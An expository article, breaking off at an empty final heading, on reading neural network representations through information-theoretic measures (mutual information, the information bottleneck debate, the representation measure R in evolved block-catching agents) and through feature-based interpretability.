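# Interpreting neural representations with and without symbolic decoding: information-theoretic and feature-based methods

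## Neural representations and the two ways of reading them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns numbers into other numbers through many simple calculations. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots are all neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network, example by example, until its answers are good enough. Programmers do not write the rules it follows, and the result is a long list of numbers with no explanation. To explain what the network does, researchers therefore examine the values inside it while it runs and try to work out how these relate to the picture, sentence or maze it is given. A pattern of internal values that stands for something is a *neural representation*, though neuroscientists and philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what counts as one.

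Researchers read these patterns in two broad ways. Information-theoretic methods measure, in bits, how much information the internal values carry about some part of the world. Feature-based methods split the internal values into pieces and name each one. The two overlap, because most information measures also depend on someone choosing which part of the world to measure against.

### Units, layers and internal states

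The smallest working part of a network is the *unit*, often loosely called a neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's *activation*, which other units then receive as input. Suppose a unit receives 1 and 0.5 through connections with weights 0.8 and −0.6. The sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the fixed function is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, the activation is about 0.46.

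Most networks arrange their units in *layers*. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and the layers in between are *hidden*. A very small network makes this easier to picture. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, gave a simulated agent 16 units and the job of catching small falling blocks while avoiding large ones. Four input units register what the agent's four upward-looking sensors detect, two output units encode a step left, a step right or no step, and ten hidden units do the rest. (Simulated evolution, instead of ordinary training, found the connections, and these need not run in tidy layers.)

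Training changes a network's weights. Afterwards the weights are fixed, and only the activations vary from one input to the next. An *internal state* is the activations of some set of units in a network at one moment. The set might be one or all ten of the hidden units of the block-catching agent at time step 12, or a whole layer of a language model as it processes a particular word. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, uses the phrase as a neutral term for measured states "that may or may not qualify as representations". The neutrality is useful because anyone with access to the network can record an internal state, but finding out whether the state represents anything takes further work.

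### Information in bits

Smoke carries information about fire, to use an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026). The two reliably occur together, so someone who sees smoke has less reason to be unsure about whether there is a fire. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age in the same way. Nobody has to intend or read a message for this to be true. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, quantifies the connection.

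The number starts from uncertainty. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the *entropy* is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)),

where the sum runs over all the values and the result is in bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain entropy as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy (one question, "heads?", is enough), two independent fair coins have 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits. Nobody can ask 0.47 of a question about a single flip, but over a long run of flips, clever questions about whole batches get close to that average.

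*Mutual information* is the drop in entropy that comes from learning a second variable:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once one knows Y. The quantity is symmetric, so Y carries exactly as much information about X as X does about Y.

Take a fair bit B and an internal state S that copies it correctly 90% of the time. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, uses the same set-up for a faulty disk drive that flips one bit in ten. Before anyone looks at S, the uncertainty about B is 1 bit. Suppose S reads 1. Then B is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and by symmetry the situation is the same, with the values swapped, if S reads 0. The remaining uncertainty is

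H(B|S) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and so I(B;S) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A copy that is right 90% of the time thus carries only about half the information of a perfect copy. One that is right 80% of the time, the rate at which two linked coins agree in one of Timme and Lapish's examples, carries about 0.28 bits, and one that is right 50% of the time carries none. If S instead shows the wrong value 90% of the time, the mutual information is still 0.53 bits, because an observer who knew about the reversal could undo it. Mutual information depends on how reliably the states go with the values of the bit, not on which state goes with which value. A researcher can therefore measure how much information a network carries without first working out its code.

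For the same reason, mutual information reveals little about how two variables are related. Timme and Lapish point out that if two neurons share 0.05 bits, their activities are related to some extent, but one might excite or inhibit the other. However, mutual information detects relations of any shape, including curved ones that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses.

Often a third variable is in play, and then the useful quantity is *conditional mutual information*, the information that X and Y still share once one knows Z:

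I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Timme and Lapish imagine three magic coins that always land alike. Any two of them share 1 bit of information, but given the third they share 0 bits, because someone who has seen the third coin can learn nothing more about the first from the second. Conditioning can also increase the shared information. If two fair coins are tossed independently and a third shows heads whenever at least one of them does, the two tossed coins share no information by themselves but share 0.19 bits given the third. For example, if the third coin shows heads and the first shows tails, the second must be heads. In work on neural networks, conditioning lets a researcher discount information that another source, such as an agent's sensors, already supplies.

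### Bits or names

This arithmetic doesn't require anyone to say what a particular internal state means. *Symbolic decoding* does, because it means reading an internal state by mapping it, or parts of it, to discrete named items such as words or concepts. People read letters and bit strings this way, and Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, notes that these codes convey meaning only through an externally defined decoder. For example, the byte 01000001 is a capital A under one convention and the number 65 under another. A trained network comes with no such convention, so researchers have to reconstruct one.

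Feature-based research tries to do that. It belongs to *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal representations and computations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), early work looked for single units whose activations lined up with visual concepts that people recognise. Later researchers turned to directions across many units and to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few active features. The main question is still close to "which concept is this unit?", even when researchers study directions or features instead of single units.

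The two approaches can differ widely, as the block-catching agent shows. To get a bit count, a researcher records the ten hidden units and the block's size over many trials, then computes how much information the units together carry about size. The result might be 0.6 bits, but this would not identify the pattern that goes with "large". To get a name, a researcher looks for a unit that is active when the block is large and quiet when it is small, and labels it "large block". If the network spreads size over several units in a code that is hard to read, the bit count will include that information, but the search for a single unit may fail. A good label, however, gives a prediction for each trial, while a bit count gives only an average.

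Still, the bit count relies on concepts named in advance, such as "block size", though these describe the world instead of the network. The agent's simulated world has 1,600 possible states (20 starting positions, two block sizes and two directions of fall, over 20 time steps). Marstaller and colleagues reduced these to four yes/no variables: whether any sensor detects the block, whether it is to the agent's left or right, whether it is small or large, and whether it is moving left or right. They concede that this choice reflects their own bias as experimenters about which aspects of the world matter.

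"Without symbols" is a matter of degree. To judge a method, one has to check who chose the world variable and whether any step names an internal state. *Readout Representation* (2025) lets the analyst choose the input itself, a compressed description of it, or any latent variable behind it as the signal of interest. Measuring against the raw input requires almost no concepts, measuring against "small or large" requires one, and measuring against "is this sentence sarcastic?" requires human judgement for every example. Researchers also make choices about the internal state. Marstaller and colleagues, for example, rounded each continuous activation to 0 or 1 before counting, which made the states discrete without naming them.

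### Carried, usable and used

A bit count or a label doesn't show whether the information helps the network. Baker and colleagues separate four aspects of representation that people easily confuse. The first is that a state carries information, meaning that it depends statistically on some feature of the world.

They call information *useful* when it bears on the system's goals. In their example, a rat searches a maze for food. Its brain may hold detailed information about the texture of the walls, but that information is useless for this task because texture doesn't help the rat find its way. If the rat instead looks for a good place to climb out, the same information becomes useful, even though the state that carries it hasn't changed. Usefulness also depends on how a researcher describes the task. "Solving the maze" and "finding food" both fit what the rat is doing, but wall texture matters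 only under the second description, because the rat could climb out and eat elsewhere.

Information can be relevant without being in a *usable format*. The standard example is the retina. The signals leaving the eye contain information about which object is in view, which is relevant to almost anything an animal might want to do, but a simple reader such as a linear decoder cannot extract it. A linear decoder compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, and it needs the signals in a form that only later processing provides. In primates, it can recover properties of objects from the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage of the visual system. The processing in between changes the format but adds no information about the object, since processing can only preserve information or lose it. Wall texture can be the reverse case, because it can be easy to decode but irrelevant to the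 maze.

The last is *actual use*, the causal effect of a state on what happens downstream. Information can be relevant and easy to read without being used. Baker and colleagues describe a task in which a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of particular clusters of dots, but only some of them contribute to the judgment. Interfering with the brain area MT changes monkeys' decisions, which is evidence that MT is one of the parts that contribute. Hu and colleagues cite empirical evidence for the gap between readable and used information. In a study of human vision, Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode the category of an object from broad parts of the visual system, but only a subset of those representations predicted how people categorised it.

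For artificial networks three words are enough. Information is *carried* if it is in the state, *usable* if a given reader could extract it, and *used* if the network's behaviour depends on it. Usefulness needs no word of its own here, because a researcher has to settle it anyway when choosing which property to look for. (Baker and colleagues also arrive at three levels, but they put usefulness and usable format together on the middle one.)

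Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An estimate of mutual information supports "carried". A *probe*, a model that learns to predict a chosen property from an internal state, supports "usable", but only for readers of the same type. "Used" generally requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the internal state to see the effect. Changing the stimulus is sometimes enough. For example, if a frog snaps at a cardboard cut-out with the shape and movement of a worm, it is presumably not relying on anything the cut-out lacks.

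Whether a linear probe can decode information from a representation does not establish whether the network uses that information. The probe can succeed on information the network never uses, and it can fail on information the network does use, because later layers can decode information nonlinearly.

Researchers seem to be aware of the gap. In a small, informal poll at a 2024 conference on computational neuroscience, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which sense of "representation" they had in mind when they thought about the subject, and which one they used in print. Some visitors thought in terms of causal use and published in terms of usability, and nobody reported the reverse. The two senses can also be confused in both ways of reading a network. A bit count is evidence that a state carries information, and a well-chosen label is evidence that a very simple reader, one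 that looks at a single unit or direction, could extract it. Either is easily mistaken for a claim about what the network does with the information.

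## Mutual information and its limits in deterministic networks

The case for mutual information as the measure of what a layer carries rests on three premises: the measure should register dependence of any shape, it should not require knowledge of the network's code, and it should give the same score to two layers that draw the same distinctions under different labels. Mutual information meets all three. The reversed copy of a bit, which scored as high as the faithful one, is an instance of a general rule. If a function ψ never turns two different states into the same one, then for a layer's state T and any property Y

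I(ψ(T);Y) = I(T;Y),

because anyone who knows ψ can undo it.

*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) relies heavily on the third property. It treats a whole layer as one variable, since an invertible change preserves the information "even if the individual neurons encode entirely different features". It therefore argues that attempts to interpret single neurons can be meaningless. This approach is nearly the opposite of feature-based research. However, the same three properties cause mutual information to miss much of what a network does to its input.

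### No layer adds information

Let X be the input, Y a label such as "cat", and T the state of some layer. By a standard identity, the information that X and T together carry about Y splits up in two ways:

I(Y;X,T) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;T|X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T).

The network computes T from X alone, so T adds nothing about Y for someone who already knows X, and I(Y;T|X) = 0. That leaves

I(Y;X) = I(Y;T) + I(Y;X|T) ≥ I(Y;T),

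since conditional mutual information is never negative. This is the *data processing inequality*. The same step applies from each layer to the next, so information about the label can only stay level or fall on its way through the network. The pixels of a photograph carry at least as much information about whether it shows a cat as any layer of the best image classifier.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) applied this to BERT, a language model that represents each word as a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. Researchers had trained many probes to find grammar in these vectors. The vectors are computed from the sentence, so they cannot carry more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, the sentence can be recovered from them, so it cannot carry more than they do.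 The two amounts are then equal, even for an untrained network, as long as it keeps all sentences distinct.

Their measurements show how far an estimate can stray from this result. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same numbers in every sentence and so cannot carry more information about its part of speech than BERT does. Yet in six of eleven languages the estimate for BERT was no higher than the one for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower, because the probes had too little training data to find everything in BERT's states. Training a network changes how easily a probe can extract the information. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) estimated that every layer holds 31.2 bits of information about the syntax of an average English sentence, of which a probe built like one of BERT's components could extract at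 most 28.0.

### The cost of ignoring labels

Invariance to relabelling has a similar drawback. Suppose a state has ten on/off units with 1,024 equally likely patterns, and the first unit shows whether a block is large. If the patterns are shuffled at random, so that each is replaced by another and no two by the same one, the state as a whole still carries 1 bit about the block's size. But any single unit now carries less than 0.001 bits about it on average, and in general the only way to read off the size is to look up the pattern in a table with 1,024 rows. For 100 units the table would need about 10³⁰ rows, so nobody could read the size in practice, even though the mutual information would still be at its maximum of 1 bit.

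If a rule fixes the label for every input, mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge this "high cost" and address it by adding a little noise, so that inputs near the boundary between two labels get less certain labels and the shape of the boundary affects the mutual information.

### The same score at every layer

The problem is worst when the researcher asks how much a layer carries about the input itself. Most trained networks are *deterministic*, which means that the same input always produces the same internal state. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, so H(X) = log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If no two inputs collide (produce the same state), the state identifies the input, H(X|T) = 0, and

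I(X;T) = 10 − 0 = 10 bits.

Every layer gets this score before and after training. If two inputs share a state, the score drops only to 9.998 bits, because an observer is left with 1 bit of uncertainty in 2 of the 1,024 cases.

Collisions are also rare in many networks. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that with a strictly increasing activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), collisions occur only for exceptional choices of weights. This is true even if deeper layers have fewer units, because a single activation can distinguish many inputs by minute differences. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can merge inputs more easily.

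*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for transformers, the design behind most language models. For two given prompts, the distance between their final states varies smoothly with the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the distance is not zero. Random starting weights therefore fall outside the zero-volume set with probability one, and they show that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth activation functions, which most current language models have.

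They also searched for collisions in real models, where arithmetic is not exact, and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. The smallest distance in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Their algorithm also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the states of GPT-2 Small without an error. It tries possible next tokens, runs the model on each and keeps the one whose state matches. Because the algorithm needs a copy of the model, its success is only weak evidence that later layers could use all of the prompt, though it is strong evidence that the states carry it.

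With continuous inputs, mutual information has no upper limit. Suppose a unit copies X, a random number between 0 and 1. Reading the copy to k binary digits gives k bits about X, and exact values have infinitely many digits. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) proves that the mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite for almost every choice of weights in networks with tanh and similar activation functions. It warns that an estimate from samples then "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the true value. Computers store only finitely many values, as *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) points out, so mutual information is finite on a real machine. But every layer then gets the same score, as with discrete inputs.

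Researchers usually avoid this problem by *binning*, which divides the range of each activation into intervals and records only the interval. Inputs whose activations fall in the same intervals then count as identical, so the measured mutual information can vary between layers and over training. However, the bins are only part of the measurement, and the network still computes with the unrounded values.

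### The information bottleneck dispute

A long argument about why deep learning works turned on those bins. In 1999 Tishby and colleagues had proposed the *information bottleneck*, a definition of a good summary. A summary T of an input X should keep what bears on a label Y and drop everything else, which means choosing T to minimise

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The number β sets how many bits about the input the summary can keep to gain one bit about the label. The best summary discards everything when β is close to zero and keeps all the information about the label when β is very large, however many bits about the input that takes. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky suggested that training drives the layers of a network towards these best summaries.

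Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea on small tanh networks with 12 binary inputs, which allow 4,096 patterns (12 bits). The labeling rule had a symmetry that sorted the patterns into 64 groups, so an ideal summary would keep only the group, which takes at most 6 bits. They divided each activation's range into 30 equal bins and followed 50 networks through training. The layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), then lost information about the input over the thousands that followed. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this *compression phase* to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples. They believed that networks avoided overfitting (fitting the training examples but failing on new ones) largely because of compression.

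In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updated from a 2018 conference paper), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same curves. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared. They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies tanh. With 30 bins, their formula gives about 2.6 bits of mutual information for a weight of 0.1, because the activations occupy only a few bins in the middle. A weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly over all the bins and gives about 4.9 bits. A weight of 100 pushes nearly every activation to either end of the range, and the estimate falls to about 1.2 bits. A network whose weights start small and grow will therefore seem to gain information and then lose it, although the exact value is always infinite. ReLU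 has no upper limit, so its activations keep spreading out as the weights grow.

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the rest of the theory. They trained tanh networks on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, and saw the same compression. Some networks compressed but still overfitted, and others did well on new examples without compressing. A smaller effect did fit the original intuition. When 70 of 100 inputs were pure noise, a network's information about those 70 rose and then fell, but the fall happened while the network was learning the task, and its total information about the input did not decrease.

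Goldfeld and colleagues showed that in a deterministic network the binned score equals the entropy of the binned state, H(Bin(T)). It is high when the states are spread over many bins and low when they fall into a few. As the bins shrink, the curves for the original network flatten towards 12 bits, the full entropy of the input. The reported compression therefore indicated that the states were clustering, mostly with other states from the same class.

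To study compression without this artefact, Goldfeld and colleagues built networks that add random noise to every hidden unit, which makes the mutual information finite and dependent on the weights. Some of these networks did compress when their hidden states clustered. Constraining the weights removed nearly all of the compression, but test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint, so compression was not what made these networks generalize. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a small network that compressed with an unbounded activation function, so Saxe and colleagues had identified only one of the routes to clustering.

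Binning also scales badly. In a network that classified handwritten digits, even two bins per unit gave almost every one of 10,000 images its own pattern, so the mutual information estimate stayed near its maximum of 13.3 bits in all layers. Later results depend heavily on the estimator. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to the range of the activations and found compression with unbounded activation functions as well. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase. However, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in a much larger image classifier.

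These disagreements are hard to settle because no bin size is neutral. Choosing one means deciding which differences between states count, which amounts to a partial theory of the network's code. Mutual information was supposed to make such a theory unnecessary. Noise in the network itself is a better basis for deciding which differences count, because it destroys small ones, but most trained networks have no noise at inference.

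### Compression in language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea at a much larger scale, using soft bins instead of hard ones. The method scales each internal state to length 1, compares its direction with 100 random reference directions, and assigns it to all of them in proportions that favour the closest. Averaging these proportions over many states gives a distribution whose entropy is easy to compute. The paper uses the drop in entropy from knowing the current token as a proxy for I(X;T), and the drop from knowing the next token as a proxy for I(T;Y). It divides both by the largest possible entropy, so the scores are fractions rather than bits.

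They used 10,000 samples of web text to follow the OLMo2 models, whose developers publish snapshots from training. The versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) first gained information about the output, then slowly lost information about the input. The version with 1 billion parameters also gained information about the output but afterwards lost little information about the input. Across 47 models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). Input information alone had a weaker, negative correlation (r = −0.38), and output information alone had almost none (r = 0.08).

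Those correlations make the measure useful for comparing models, but they don't support the claim that networks discard their input. If the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues applies to these models, every state still identifies the whole prompt, and the exact information about the current token never changes. The spread of the states changes instead, as in the small tanh networks. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to estimate the true entropy, and they keep the text sample fixed so that the scores are comparable. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), which introduced the estimator, likewise describes the kind of entropy that inspired it as a measure of how "non-uniform" a distribution is. Conklin and colleagues' claim that models become "optimally compressed" also relies on a simplified limit, the line where input and output information are equal, which is looser than the true bottleneck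 limit. *FlowNIB* (2025) uses a different method, training a separate network to estimate the information and dividing the result by the square of the states' effective dimension.

Compression can also vary from layer to layer within a trained model. Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models compress their states in the middle layers and expand them again later, and argued that the compressed layers hold the best representations. By contrast, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found that states between 40% and 60% of the way through the models, where they were most compressed or had just begun to expand, captured the meaning of a text poorly and depended most on its exact wording.

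## Representation as information that the senses do not currently supply

If a researcher measures exactly how much each layer carries about a network's input, nearly every layer of a deterministic network gets the same score. Marstaller and colleagues measured something else in their block-catching agents: how much the internal states reveal about the agent's surroundings beyond what its sensors show at that moment. They call this quantity R, for representation:

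R = I(E;M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|M,S).

Here E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors, and M the state of the hidden and output units. H(E|S) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains for an observer who sees only the sensor readings. H(E|M,S) is what remains when the observer can also read the internal states.

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that robots should react to the world directly and could do without internal models of it. Marstaller and colleagues thought that this approach had stalled, because many tasks require knowledge of the past or of the context. They proposed the measure R as a way to detect internal models in networks that nobody had designed. They took from the philosopher John Haugeland the idea that a representation stands in for something the agent is not currently perceiving. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution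 of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2015) informally describes R as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

### Cameras, memories and symbols

A camera's chip maps the scene onto the camera's internal state, so the two share a lot of information. Marstaller and colleagues do not count this shared information as representation, because the camera only translates what reaches it. The measure R excludes it by conditioning on the sensor readings S. If S determines the internal state M, an observer who already knows S learns nothing more about the environment E from M, so H(E|M,S) = H(E|S) and R = 0.

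Some cameras still have representations under this definition. Suppose a camera keeps a picture of a room after someone puts the lens cap on. The sensors now read black, but the stored picture still shows whether there is a chair in the room. If the chair was equally likely to be present or absent, R = 1 bit. Marstaller and colleagues also object that what an agent represents depends on its goals, and a camera has none. The formula for R does not include goals, which they consider separately by checking whether agents with a higher R perform better.

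An agent that remembers what it saw gets the same score as the capped camera. Suppose a block is equally likely to be moving left or right. One step ago the sensors showed the direction and a hidden unit stored it, and now the sensors show nothing. The blank reading leaves H(E|S) = 1 bit, the hidden unit removes all of it, and

R = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the memory were right only 90% of the time, R would be 0.53 bits, as for the unreliable copy of a bit. If the sensors still showed the direction, H(E|S) and R would both be 0, even with a perfect memory. R is an average over all time steps, so an agent that always remembers the direction but also sees it half the time has an R of 0.5 bits. The phrase "with its eyes closed" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because time steps when the agent both sees and remembers the direction add nothing to R, although the agent would still know the direction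 if its eyes were shut.

Marstaller and colleagues allow representations to be symbolic or "sub-symbolic" as long as measurable internal states encode them. Since mutual information ignores the network's code, R is the same whether one unit stores the direction or a pattern across ten units does, and no step of the calculation requires a name for the pattern. (The stored information can also be out of date or wrong, so an agent can misrepresent its world.)

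### The block-catching experiment

The agent is six squares wide and moves along the bottom row of a 20 × 20 grid whose left and right edges join. It has two sensors at each end and a blind gap of two squares in the middle. At each time step, a block two or four squares wide falls one row and drifts one square left or right, and the agent can move one square.

The blind gap makes it difficult to tell which blocks to catch. Only three of the eight sensor patterns that can occur reveal the block's size, and the agent needs readings from at least two time steps to work out which way the block is moving, so an agent that only reacts to its current readings cannot solve the task.

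Marstaller and colleagues evolved two kinds of controller, each with 16 nodes. One was a neural network with tanh units, whose wiring and weights could both evolve. The other was a *Markov brain*, a network of on/off nodes connected by small logic gates that each read at most four nodes and set at most four. The gates followed fixed rules in this experiment, though Markov brains can also use gates that act at random. The researchers started each run with 100 random controllers, tested every controller on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and copied the better ones more often, with mutations. They did 200 runs of 10,000 generations for each kind of controller.

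Markov brains reached a perfect score in 18 of the 200 runs. No neural network did, though the best made 77 of 80 decisions correctly. Average R rose over the generations in both, but more in the Markov brains. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to perform better, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.55 (1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly). For neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which chance could easily explain.

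Marstaller and colleagues suspect that memories are harder to form with tanh units than with arbitrary logic. Rounding each activation to 0 or 1 may also explain part of the gap in R between the tanh networks and the Markov brains, and perhaps part of the missing correlation. Marstaller and colleagues argue that rounding causes no bias in R because the corrections for bin size cancel, but they cancel exactly only for very fine bins, and rounding uses just two. A rounded state is a function of the original one, so rounding can lower R but never raise it. The Markov brains were already binary, so they lost nothing. Skipping the rounding would not help much, because a recurrent network with exact activations rarely reaches the same state from two different histories. Its R would be close to the maximum that past sensor readings allow, whether or not it had evolved to do anything useful.

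The poor results of the neural networks do not seem to reflect a general limit either. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, repeated the task in a narrower, taller world with 400 runs for each kind of system. This time 130 runs of a recurrent neural network ended with a perfect score, compared with 154 runs of Markov brains and 64 of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which have special units for storing information.

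### Does a higher R help?

R measures the information that the internal states carry, and its correlation with performance is only indirect evidence that agents use that information. Marstaller and colleagues offer some further evidence. As the Markov brains evolved, their current sensor readings predicted their next movements less and less well, while the variety of the movements stayed about the same. The movements must therefore have depended increasingly on the internal states, which are the only other influence on them in these agents. The effect was weaker in the neural networks.

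Schossau and colleagues tested the connection more directly by rewarding R during evolution. They multiplied each agent's fitness by a factor that grew with its R. Over 128 runs, these agents adapted faster and ended with better average performance than agents selected for performance alone. Their explanation is that a mutation which improves memory may have no effect on behaviour at first. Such a mutation is easily lost, but rewarding R can preserve it until a later mutation makes use of it.

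This explanation assumes that R and performance do not always rise and fall together, as Schossau and colleagues say. An agent may represent an approaching threat but fail to respond, and in an easier task an agent may do well by reacting to its sensors alone. In an earlier experiment with fixed wiring, Marstaller and colleagues saw neural networks improve at the task while R stayed roughly constant.

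Even in this task, a successful agent may need to store little. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, examined Markov brains with perfect scores on a version of block-catching. They found that many facts about the block were missing from the brains' internal states, even in the last quarter of each trial. One brain retained only the direction in which to move. It could forget the block's size because it had already positioned itself correctly relative to the block. Bohm and colleagues suggest that agents may "offload" memory by moving so that their position and what they see there preserve the result of an earlier decision. R excludes information that the agent has stored in the world and can read back through its sensors.

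### Which concept, which unit, which moment

R can also be calculated for a single concept, by replacing E with one variable such as the block's size, or for a single node, by replacing M with that node. For example, I(E₁;M₁₂|S) is the information node 12 carries about whether the block is to the left or right, given the sensors.

Marstaller and colleagues needed such a measure because even after reducing one perfect Markov brain's complete wiring to eight logical rules that predict every node exactly, they found its strategy hard to understand. By measuring R for each node and concept, they found that some of its nodes specialised in one concept while others carried several, and that these roles changed as the brain evolved. Most concepts were "smeared" over several nodes, and two nodes together could provide more information than the sum of what each provided alone.

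One of the four concepts is whether any sensor detects the block. The sensor readings S fully determine this variable, so its R at the same time step is zero. In 2018, Hintze and colleagues used only the other three concepts (size, location and direction).

To find out whether the agents represent the present or the past, Marstaller and colleagues also compared the internal states with earlier states of the environment:

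R₍t−1₎ = I(E₍t−1₎;M₍t₎|S₍t₎).

In both kinds of controller, R was higher for the environment one step ago than for the present, peaked at two steps ago, and was lower at three. The paper attributes the peak to the two steps it takes to detect the direction and act on it. However, a block's size and direction never change during a trial, so the differences must come from the other two variables. Part of the increase may reflect only a modest form of memory. The current sensor readings show whether a sensor is active now but not whether one was active earlier, so the internal states can add more information about the earlier environment.

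### Concepts return through the environment

R doesn't require names for internal states, but it depends on the four variables that Marstaller and colleagues chose to describe the environment. If an agent tracked the block's exact column, R would count only the information about whether the block was to the left or right. The researchers accept that these variables underestimate what an agent could discover.

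A finer description might seem to solve the problem. Suppose E records which of the 80 trials is running and which of the 20 time steps it has reached. If the agent follows fixed rules and always starts in the same state, E then determines M. Conditional mutual information is symmetric, so

R = H(M|S) − H(M|E,S) = H(M|S) − 0 = H(M|S).

Any change in the internal states that the sensors do not explain would now count as representation, even activity unrelated to the block's size, position or movement. R gets its meaning from the coarse concepts. The best defence of the measure is that choosing E amounts to choosing a question, and that anyone can see the choice and try another. But R avoids symbolic decoding only for the network's internal states, because someone still has to choose the concepts that make up E.

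### Networks without memory

In a *feedforward* network, activations pass from input to output without loops, so M is a function of S and H(M|S) = 0. R cannot exceed H(M|S), so R = 0 for every choice of E, and even an excellent image classifier gets the same score as a camera.

Schossau and colleagues acknowledge that R may be useless for a simple classifier of this kind. Hintze and colleagues (2018) explain that this need not be a defect, because R is meant to capture representation in the cognitive science sense, an internal model of something in the world. In machine learning, a representation is usually a version of the input that makes a task easier. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that R does not measure most of what researchers want to know about an image classifier.

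Whether R is zero also depends on timing. In the block-catching agents, all nodes update at once, so a hidden unit that copies a sensor holds the reading from one step earlier. Together, the earlier and current readings can reveal the block's direction, in which case R is positive even though the unit only delays a signal.

R also leaves out information stored in a network's fixed weights. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent in a world with n states and m possible actions, where every set of rules for how actions change the state is equally likely beforehand. They prove that an optimal policy (a fixed choice of action for each state) carries exactly n log m bits about those rules. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. Yet an agent that looks up the action for the state it sees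 would have an R of zero, because its internal states carry no information beyond what its sensors supply. The two results are compatible because Harwood and colleagues compare policies across many possible worlds, while R compares the changing states of one agent in one world.

For a transformer, the score R depends on what is treated as the sensor state S. Suppose a text mentions either a river or a loan, with equal probability, and later contains the word "bank". Let E be the meaning of "bank". If S is the whole text so far, it determines every internal state and R = 0. If S is only the current token, "bank", it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about E. The internal state also depends on the earlier words, so it may remove that uncertainty, and R can be as high as 1 bit. Both choices of S are defensible, because the model can access the earlier text at every step, but that text is also, in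 a sense, its past.

The second choice brings back the problem with exact measurements. If the state identifies the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for almost all weights, it contains all the information about E that the prompt does. R would then equal the information about E that the earlier words add to the current one. That depends only on the text, so a trained model and one with random weights would get the same score.

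### The private coin

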